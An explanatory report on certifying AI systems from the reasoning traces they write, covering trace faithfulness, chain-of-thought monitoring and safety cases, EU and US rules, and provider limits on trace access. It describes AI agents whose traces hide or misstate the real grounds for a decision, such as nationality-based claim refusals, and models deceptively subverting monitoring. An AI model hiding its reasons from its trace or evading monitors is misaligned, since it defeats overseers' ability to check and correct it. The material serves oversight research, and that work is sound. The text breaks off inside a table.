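# Certifying AI systems on reasoning records they generate themselves

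## What it means to certify an AI system on its own reasoning record

Certifying an AI system on its own reasoning record means deciding whether the system meets a requirement by reading text it generated on the way to its answers. These systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks for companies. Many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers read traces to find faults in their models. Auditors, regulators and companies also increasingly treat traces as evidence that a system follows the rules. A trace offered as evidence becomes part of a record that the system under examination wrote and that the company seeking a favourable finding usually holds.

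One existing proposal for certificates of this kind is *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised auditing of AI services. In its procedure for medicine, a clinical AI system submits the trace behind a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Programs verify the calculations, and other language models check the evidence the system takes from the patient's notes. Reasoning that passes receives an attestation on a blockchain, which the clinic can use for regulatory compliance.

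In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads the claim form, the policy, photographs and repair estimates, then pays the claim, refuses it or refers it to an investigator. Many files also contain the claimant's nationality, for instance on a copy of a passport. The insurer wants a certificate that nationality does not affect the agent's decisions, and it sends the certifier the agent's reasoning traces for 3,000 decisions. The certifier's staff read all of them and find none that gives nationality as a reason. How strongly this finding supports certification depends first on how the traces were produced.

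### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and software adjusts it to favour the kinds of attempts that earn reward.

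*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually plain case of training a model without grading the content of its reasoning. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Software rewarded it only for matching the known correct answer and following this format. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with passages in which it went back over earlier steps and tried another approach.

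*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the reward rule in general form. In slightly simpler notation, let z be the trace, a the model's final answer and y the correct answer. Then

R(z, a) = 1 if a = y, and 0 otherwise,

and training adjusts the model so that the average of R over many questions becomes as large as possible.

The trace z does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can raise the reward only by helping the model reach a correct answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares traces with activations, the numbers a model computes internally, because training shapes both through their contribution to the result. The rule does not reward a trace for looking respectable, so a trace may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Korbak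 and colleagues also argue that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each token, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

The same rule explains why a trace is not guaranteed to be true. A trace that misdescribes the decision but ends in a correct answer gets the same reward as an accurate one. Reasoning short enough to fit inside the model's layers also does not have to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks in which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks in which it only tends to. For the second kind, they hold, reading the trace can catch some misbehaviour but is not by itself strong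 evidence of safety. The insurer's case is probably of the second kind. Planning a complicated fraud takes many steps, but marking down a claim because of a passport takes hardly any, and the agent could do it without mentioning nationality in the trace.

Commercial models also depart from the pure scheme. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and also trained it for consistent language. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty in training. Developers thus partly choose the tone and length of such traces.

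How closely traces follow the computation in practice has to be measured. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body, describes traces as often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning but not guaranteed to match it perfectly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes improves faithfulness, the fit between trace and computation, but only up to a plateau. So the certifier has good reason to read the 3,000 traces, but cannot tell from the training method alone whether a particular trace is accurate.

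### Audits, certificates and declarations

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines several words that people use loosely about AI. An audit is a process of obtaining information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils requirements fixed in advance. An attestation is the issue of a statement that fulfilment has been demonstrated. It is a declaration if the object's provider issues the statement, and a certification if the issuer is a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An audit may end without a certificate, but a certificate presupposes an independent evaluation, as the US government's NTIA points out in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

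If the insurer's compliance department reads the traces and signs a statement, the insurer has only made a declaration. The same is true if it hires an outside consultant who works under its control. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* (2018), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, rejects the term "self-certification" for such statements because readers may confuse them with the work of certification bodies.

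The European Union's AI Act makes this confusion easy. Under the rule as it stood before recent amendments, given in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems without an outside body for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, except biometrics. The provider then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system meets the requirements, according to an annex reprinted in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about the most capable systems. They class access to traces as "gray-box" access, which is more than questioning a model through its public interface but less than full access to its weights and internal components.

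ISO/IEC also separates verification, which confirms a claim about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The insurer's application needs both, because the 3,000 traces concern past decisions, while the customers who rely on the certificate will mostly care about the agent's future decisions.

### Why certifiers want evidence about the process

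The traces are process evidence, meaning evidence about how the agent reached its decisions. The certifier could instead use outcome evidence, which consists of the decisions and their effects. A standard outcome measure for discrimination is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in one group by the rate in the most favoured group. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) gives an example of a credit approval system that fails because it scores 0.65 against a threshold of 0.80, the "four-fifths rule" of US employment guidelines.

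This measure can miss real discrimination. In an invented example, 150 of the 3,000 claimants share a nationality. The agent pays 90% of all other claims but refuses an extra three in every hundred of the 150 purely because of nationality. It therefore breaks the rule in four or five files and pays 87% of the group's claims. The ratio is 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97, well above the threshold. A significance test would do little better. With so few people in the smaller group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about five percentage points in either direction at the usual 95% level, so the test would usually miss a real gap of three points.

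A wide gap could still have a lawful explanation, because nationality may go together with region, type of policy or the documents that people can supply, and any of these might account for the difference. Other outcomes become known late or never. A claimant whom the agent wrongly refused may complain a year later, or may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

Some rules also concern reasons. A ban on using a protected attribute such as nationality applies to what went into a decision, and two agents could make identical decisions while only one of them obeyed the ban. In medicine, *TRUST* starts from the premise that clinical systems must demonstrate sound reasoning as well as accuracy. Reasoning also matters to those who monitor AI agents for dangerous behaviour. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues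 (2026) judge the chain of thought to be the most informative monitoring signal at present. They regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient by itself. Refusing a claim, for example, is an ordinary act for an insurer's agent and is not incriminating in itself.

### Trace, summary, explanation and log

A company that offers "the AI's reasoning" to a certifier may mean any of four things.

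| Material | Who or what produces it | What the insurer's file would contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The agent, before it decides | Pages of working on the policy terms, with doubts and changes of direction | Can omit or misstate what drove the decision |
| Summary of the trace | Usually the model's provider, from the finished trace | A tidy paragraph of considerations | Can lose doubts and reversals, or add coherence |
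| Explanation written afterwards | The agent or another writer, for a reader | The letter that tells the claimant why the insurer refused | Aims at clarity or persuasion |
| Action log | Software outside the model, as the agent works | Files opened, databases queried, sums paid, times | Shows what the agent did, seldom why |

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) arranges most of this material in access tiers, from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation for users. Each step away from the computation can lose information or distort it. For example, a trace may show an agent hesitating over a foreign address and then dropping the concern. A summariser may well leave out the hesitation as clutter,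 even though the certifier would have wanted to see it.

The action log does not fit on this scale, because the model does not write it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the AI Act's requirement of automatic logging for high-risk systems. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a signed, tamper-evident statement for each piece of work an agent completes, with start and end times, a digital fingerprint of the outcome and links to the session logs. The statement may also include a prose summary of the process, so one signed file can hold two different kinds of evidence. The signature makes later changes to the file detectable, but it does not show that the summary is true.

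Much of a log's value is that it can contradict an agent's account of itself. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audits an AI companion by comparing its description of itself with its users' judgements, its logs and its source code, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. In the insurer's case, the log could show that the agent never opened the passport copy. But if the claim form lists nationality, the agent reads it every time, and whether nationality affected the decision would have to be marked unresolved.

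### The links between model and certificate

For the 3,000 traces to support the certificate, five things must hold together.

1. The insurer's systems captured the traces whole, and the insurer disclosed them intact.
2. The traces give the real reasons for the decisions.
3. A reader, whether a person or another AI model, would spot a breach that a trace revealed.
4. The prospect of grading has not changed what the agent writes.
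5. The traces still describe the version of the agent that handles claims today.

Li and colleagues offer a way to keep track of the items in the middle of this list. They draw a chain from model to trace to output to monitor, and ask anyone who makes a claim about oversight to mark each link the claim needs as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their worked example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to false appeals to authority. The link to the monitor is supported because a monitoring model classified all 22 test cases correctly. The link from the model's computation to the trace is unsupported. Most traces mentioned the authority, but the tests did not establish that the mention matched the authority's effect inside the model. The university also assumed that the answer depended on the stated reasoning. On that evidence, it may use the monitor to flag swayed answers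 in similar cases, but may not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. The insurer's request is close to this second use.

Their scheme limits every conclusion to the scope of the evidence behind it, but a certificate also covers months of decisions that nobody has examined. That is why the list includes the fourth and fifth links. The fourth is at risk if a developer starts to reward traces that look compliant, because z then enters the reward rule and the model can earn reward through its wording. Updates put the fifth link at risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

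Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. If a trace left out the real reason, neither perfect custody of the files nor a careful reader can recover it. A certifier who is 90% confident of each link, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 59% confident that all five hold. A broken link would not mean that the insurer's agent discriminates, but the certifier would need other evidence to know that the agent is fair.

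## What laws, codes and audit schemes ask for

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI rules, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the best-known private standards do not provide for a certificate based on reasoning traces alone. The closest thing to one is the blockchain attestation proposed in *TRUST*. Traces already count as compliance evidence, but mostly as one item in a larger file that a developer compiles about its own model. The most detailed rules on traces are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products.

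### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones on the European market. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their accompanying statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary. The Commission presents the chapter as a way for providers to comply with the AI Act, but the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

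A signatory's main submission is a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has given the office an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

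Measure 7.3 requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories". A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes through a task. The company must also supply any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one. The measure does not mention chains of thought, so a company could perhaps submit an agent's tool calls and messages without its reasoning.

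Five samples are also too few to catch rare misconduct reliably. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, and its trace reveals this every time, five random runs have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including a case. The AI Office would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. The samples are better suited to their stated purpose of helping outsiders interpret the evaluation results.

Other measures deal with the quality of the traces. Measure 5.1 includes filtering out training data that might lead to unfaithful traces among its examples of safety mitigations. Point 2(c) of Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe the limits of its mitigations. Its example is that training on examples of undesirable behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. A developer that trains its model against suspicious-looking reasoning would have such a limit to describe.

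Measure 7.5 concerns changes that affect how well risk management works in general. Its examples include information about how effective mitigations are, such as a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. The measure sets no threshold or test for legibility, so a company whose new model writes its reasoning in compressed fragments would have to judge for itself whether the change is material.

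The rules on updates may make legibility matter more. Under Measure 7.2, a company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report when one of those conditions arises. So a company that calls its model acceptably safe because a monitor reads the model's reasoning ought to list the loss of readable reasoning as such a condition, and would then have to update the report if the traces stopped being readable. Further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also trigger an update. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the change. It must also produce a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such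 as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

Outside evaluators may also read a model's chains of thought. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluation teams to adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, raw output scores and chains of thought. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, whom a company must normally bring in. A company can do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. After release, Measure 3.5 provides for an adequate number of independent evaluators to have access, free of charge, to the chains of thought where available. The company may not train its models on these evaluators' test runs without permission.

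The chapter's glossary comes closest to stating when a reasoning trace can be trusted. It gives ways to show that an evaluation measures what it should. One is to use reasoning traces that are representative of the model's "inner workings" and legible to evaluators. These two conditions correspond to faithfulness and legibility. A person can check legibility by reading the trace, but the chapter gives no method for establishing that a trace represents the model's inner workings, and the trace's value as evidence depends mainly on that.

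If the assessment goes badly, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company decides this itself, but the AI Office can now challenge its decision. The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the AI Act, it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider does not receive a certificate even for a faultless Model Report. The report would not help the insurer much either, because it covers the underlying model, goes to the AI Office and need not cover claims handling.

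### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act also has rules on event logging and explanations for high-risk systems, which apply whether or not a company has signed a code. Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention the system's reasoning.

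Companies and researchers have mostly read the duty the same way. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes current approaches as focused on inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. It calls for records of those interactions, which would help a certifier check whether an employee really reviewed a refusal but would not show why the model recommended it.

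Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers, the businesses that use the systems. If a claimant complains a year after a refusal, a company that kept its logs for only six months may no longer have the relevant one.

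None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended text, most systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

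The right to an explanation has a different timetable. People can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" under the European Commission's *Article 86* if the deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. It is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

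Even when it works fully, the right will not entitle anyone to see a trace, because a deployer can meet it with an account written afterwards. The insurer may not have to provide even that, since Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and an agent that settles motor or household claims seems to fall outside it. If so, the insurer keeps its 3,000 traces by choice, and the AI Act sets no standard for how it should keep them.

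Authorities have stronger powers to obtain evidence than claimants do. The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials may enter premises, copy data on any medium, order a company to give access to its system and retain data, and appoint independent auditors. These powers are broad enough to cover stored traces. A company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and if it refuses an inspection it risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. An equality body with doubts about an AI system might therefore obtain more evidence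 than the person the system refused, provided the company kept it.

### State laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and their developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will assess and control severe risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Reasoning traces can appear in all of these documents, but only where a developer chooses to rely on them.

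The laws differ most in who checks companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to verify what they claim. New York's legislature first passed a requirement for independent audits, but negotiators later dropped it, according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its independent audit requirement. The Illinois reporting deadlines below come from *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, published by Developments Today, which described the bill before it became law.

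| State | What developers report | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | None |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Safety framework; summaries of third-party testing; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if severe harm is imminent | Independent audit against the company's own framework |
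| Massachusetts (Section 164, pending) | Results of tests for catastrophic risk | Tests by independent evaluators |

In California, a developer that fails to report, misstates a risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general has to seek in court. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may well discover such an incident by reading a trace. The developer also decides whether what it has read is serious enough to report, and usually no one outside the company has seen the trace.

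An Illinois auditor would see more, but would check only whether the company follows its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an automated monitor will read the reasoning of every agent working inside the company. The auditor can establish whether the monitor ran, how much of the traffic it covered and whether staff followed up its alerts. If they find no problems, the company complies with its framework, even if the traces leave out what drove the agents' actions. A company could also pass more easily by promising less. Industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit duty as premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak, and for the frameworks as a whole it probably is, since auditors are used to checking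 companies against their own written promises. The argument is stronger when a company promises that traces are faithful, because auditors have no agreed method for testing that.

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would go further, requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that developers would have to hire these evaluators every four months, and that Anthropic is at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to set the strictest state-level safeguards in the country. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators would examine the models themselves, and they would have an obvious use for reasoning traces.

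The provision may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill was still in a conference committee of both chambers in early December. If the chambers do not pass a common text by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

### Safety cases that rely on reading traces

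Developers have their own reasons to use reasoning traces in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can support part of such an argument. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model became able to undermine human control by stealth, the company's initial response would be to have an automated monitor read the model's explicit reasoning. The company acknowledged that this would no longer be enough once a model could reason effectively in ways the monitor could not follow.

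Julian Schulz set out the logic of such an argument in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025). The developer has to establish two things:

1. Without a written chain of thought, the model is not capable of the dangerous behaviour.
2. If the model does write out the reasoning that the behaviour needs, monitoring will detect it.

Together, the two claims cover every route to the harm. A developer can test the first by making the model answer without a trace and measuring what it can still do, and the second by giving the monitor traces from models deliberately made to misbehave.

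The argument works for a long, difficult plan, such as a covert attack on the company's own servers. It fails for the insurer because a model can mark down a claim over a passport without writing out any reasoning. A developer may therefore have a respectable safety case against sabotage that gives its customers no assurance about discrimination, even though the model writes the same kind of traces in both settings.

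The developer's staff read these arguments, sometimes along with outsiders it invites. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access to reasoning traces from GPT-5. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about the model and its development, and could not fully check those answers. A bad finding may lead a developer to delay a release, add safeguards or restrict who can use the model. Under the EU code, a signatory's argument from traces would belong in the justification that Measure 7.2 requires, where the AI Office can question it. Elsewhere the developer generally decides what to do about an unfavourable review.

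### Private standards and the attestation of traces

The private standards do lead to certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. An applicant shows an accredited certification body its risk assessments, assignments of responsibility, records and internal audits. The standard's list of controls includes event logs, at least while an AI system is in use. The auditors may look at some logs, which might contain traces, to see whether the procedure works, but the certificate concerns the organisation's management. An applicant must correct any serious failure the auditors find before it can be certified, and a company that is already certified can lose its certificate. The insurer could hold a valid certificate while its agent discriminated,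 provided that it ran a reasonable process for finding and correcting such faults.

AIUC-1 is closer to the insurer's request because it concerns AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for agents, created it. An applicant submits evidence of its policies and technical safeguards, an independent auditor reviews them, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, produces harmful output or takes actions it should not. The tests are repeated while the certificate is valid. Logs of the agent's activity support the audit and any later investigation. An applicant that fails a mandatory requirement must fix the fault before it can be certified. Certification therefore depends mostly on how the agent behaves under test, and the auditor does not need to believe the agent's account of its reasons.

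In *TRUST*, by contrast, the applicant submits the trace itself. The design breaks the reasoning into smaller steps and distributes them among programs, language models and human experts, whose votes decide whether each step is sound. Reasoning that fails receives no attestation. Because no single reader controls the verdict, the design addresses one weakness of an ordinary audit.

However, the checkers can judge only the reasoning that the system wrote down. If the insurer sent its 3,000 traces through such a procedure, each would pass as long as its stated grounds were sound and the claim file supported them. The trace for a claim that the agent refused because of nationality could pass too, if the agent had cited a plausible ground in the policy terms. The attestation would also have no legal force as an AI Act certificate, because only bodies designated under the Act may carry out its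 third-party conformity assessments.

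## Who produces, stores and discloses the record

An insurer that built its claims agent on one of the leading commercial models would probably have no raw reasoning traces to submit. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the insurer's software sends it claims and receives answers through an API, the developer's interface for paying customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the raw trace and return at most a summary. The insurer's 3,000 "traces" would therefore be summaries, and it would have those only if someone had turned them on.

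At least two companies, the provider that runs the model and the insurer that deploys it, therefore decide what the certifier can read. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, distinguishes these roles because providers and deployers can undermine oversight in different ways. A deployer, for instance, can lie about which model it is running.

### What the provider passes on

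Li and colleagues divide the record into four access tiers. The provider keeps the internal activations (Tier I) and the raw trace (Tier II). The insurer can obtain the processed trace (Tier III), but it fully controls only the explanation it sends to claimants (Tier IV). Li and colleagues tested only Tiers I and II, so they did not measure how often a summary drops hedges or self-corrections.

Some decisions may have no reasoning record. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the company's current Claude models adjust how much they reason to suit the request, and may skip reasoning on a simple one. An insurer could therefore receive only an answer on a routine windscreen claim. When Claude does reason, a different model writes the summary of its reasoning. Anthropic also returns some passages only in encrypted form for safety reasons.

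OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes one for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

| Provider | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No display setting returns it | Off by default on the newest models | A full copy in the "signature" field of each block of reasoning |
| OpenAI | The API does not expose it | Only if the customer opts in | Included by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
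| Google | The API outputs only the summary | Off by default | A "thought signature" with every reasoning step |

Customers pay for the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, and OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. The insurer can therefore tell how much text it is missing, but not what that text contains.

Providers can also change these terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic warned in an older guide, *Extended thinking*, that its way of summarising might change. A developer on Google's forum complains in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that summaries suddenly stopped arriving for requests that had previously produced them. An insurer that collects evidence for a year may end up with several kinds of record, or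 with gaps it notices only when the certifier asks for the missing records.

It cannot easily avoid this by telling the agent to write its reasoning into the answer. On several current models, Anthropic may refuse requests that try to extract the internal reasoning this way. Even if the agent complied, it would produce an explanation written for a reader, which belongs to Tier IV.

The insurer could instead choose a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own servers. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, gives full access to its reasoning text, according to users in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. The insurer would then have Tier II, and with some technical effort Tier I. It alone would also control the record, so the certifier would have to trust the applicant instead of a supplier.

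### Why providers withhold raw traces

The main reason providers give today for hiding reasoning is to prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, and reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes copying campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. Some copiers edited the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt and print its own reasoning. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks whether anyone has changed the conversation preceding a block of reasoning, and if so, rejects the request or drops the block. OpenAI likewise removes reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models or, since GPT-6.2, edits the earlier conversation.

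Encrypted reasoning can contain personal information that a person inspecting the conversation cannot see. To protect privacy, Anthropic lets only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, send it back to the model on some models.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it argued that hiding the model's reasoning trace protects its value as evidence. The company wanted to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, which required not training it to comply with policy or suit users' preferences. It did not want to show customers reasoning that lacked this training, so it hid the trace. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason. The monitoring argument is serious, because such training makes a trace worse evidence. But only the developer can use that evidence unless it gives others access.

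Critics object to records they cannot read. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes searching the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent for its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna advises people to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail", and reports that the full text requires an enterprise agreement. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue more broadly that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny.

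Others accept the danger of copying but deny that it justifies keeping evaluators out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, proposes that outsiders work with sensitive material in isolated environments. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from wider access, but its proposal answers the objection. The threat of thousands of fake accounts is a good reason not to send raw traces to every customer, but a much weaker reason to refuse one certifier who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reads the traces on the provider's premises.

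The best evidence about the insurer's agent therefore belongs to a supplier that has not applied for certification. The insurer can ask for a contract that gives its certifier access to raw traces, and a large customer may get one. Otherwise the certifier has to work from summaries, the action log and its own tests.

### Who keeps the record, and who picks the sample

A customer can save the encrypted reasoning but cannot read it. The saved files would help in an audit if the provider agreed to decrypt them, but the Anthropic and OpenAI guides describe no such service. The companies provide the encrypted text so that the model can use its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. The text also has a limited useful life, because OpenAI does not carry reasoning from one family of models to another. A certifier could not load the insurer's files into its own account with either company.

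Leaving storage to the provider has drawbacks too. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that the API does not return encrypted reasoning for responses that OpenAI stores. The customer wanted it to resume conversations after 30 days, which suggests that the stored copies do not last much longer. That would fall far short of the AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems.

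Some businesses choose what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention, usually to protect confidential information. They receive the encrypted reasoning with each response, and if OpenAI keeps no copy, theirs is the only one. In that case, an insurer that refused a claim would hold the encrypted reasoning behind the refusal, but OpenAI would hold the key. If the claimant complained, neither company could read the reasoning without the other's help.

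Even a complete and readable archive can mislead a certifier if the applicant chooses which traces to submit. In an invented example, an insurer's agent decides 60,000 claims in a year, and 60 of the traces openly give nationality as a reason. If the certifier draws 3,000 traces at random, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60. If the insurer selects the 3,000, it can search the archive for "nationality" and leave those files out, so the certifier would receive genuine traces but none that mention nationality.

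An honest insurer can produce a similar gap by accident. It might hold back claims still in dispute, on its lawyers' advice, or submit only the files for which its logging software worked. A certifier would most want to examine the disputed refusals. The certifier therefore needs to draw the sample itself, using a list of all decisions taken from the payment system or the claims register rather than from the archive of traces. The insurer would then have to explain any claim on the list that has no trace.

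### Three levels of access for evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before release usually see more than customers do, though how much they see varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, each including everything in the one before, so that evaluators, companies and officials can say precisely what access somebody had. They match the levels to the terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" in the EU code of practice, which asks for appropriate access without specifying what that is.

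| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
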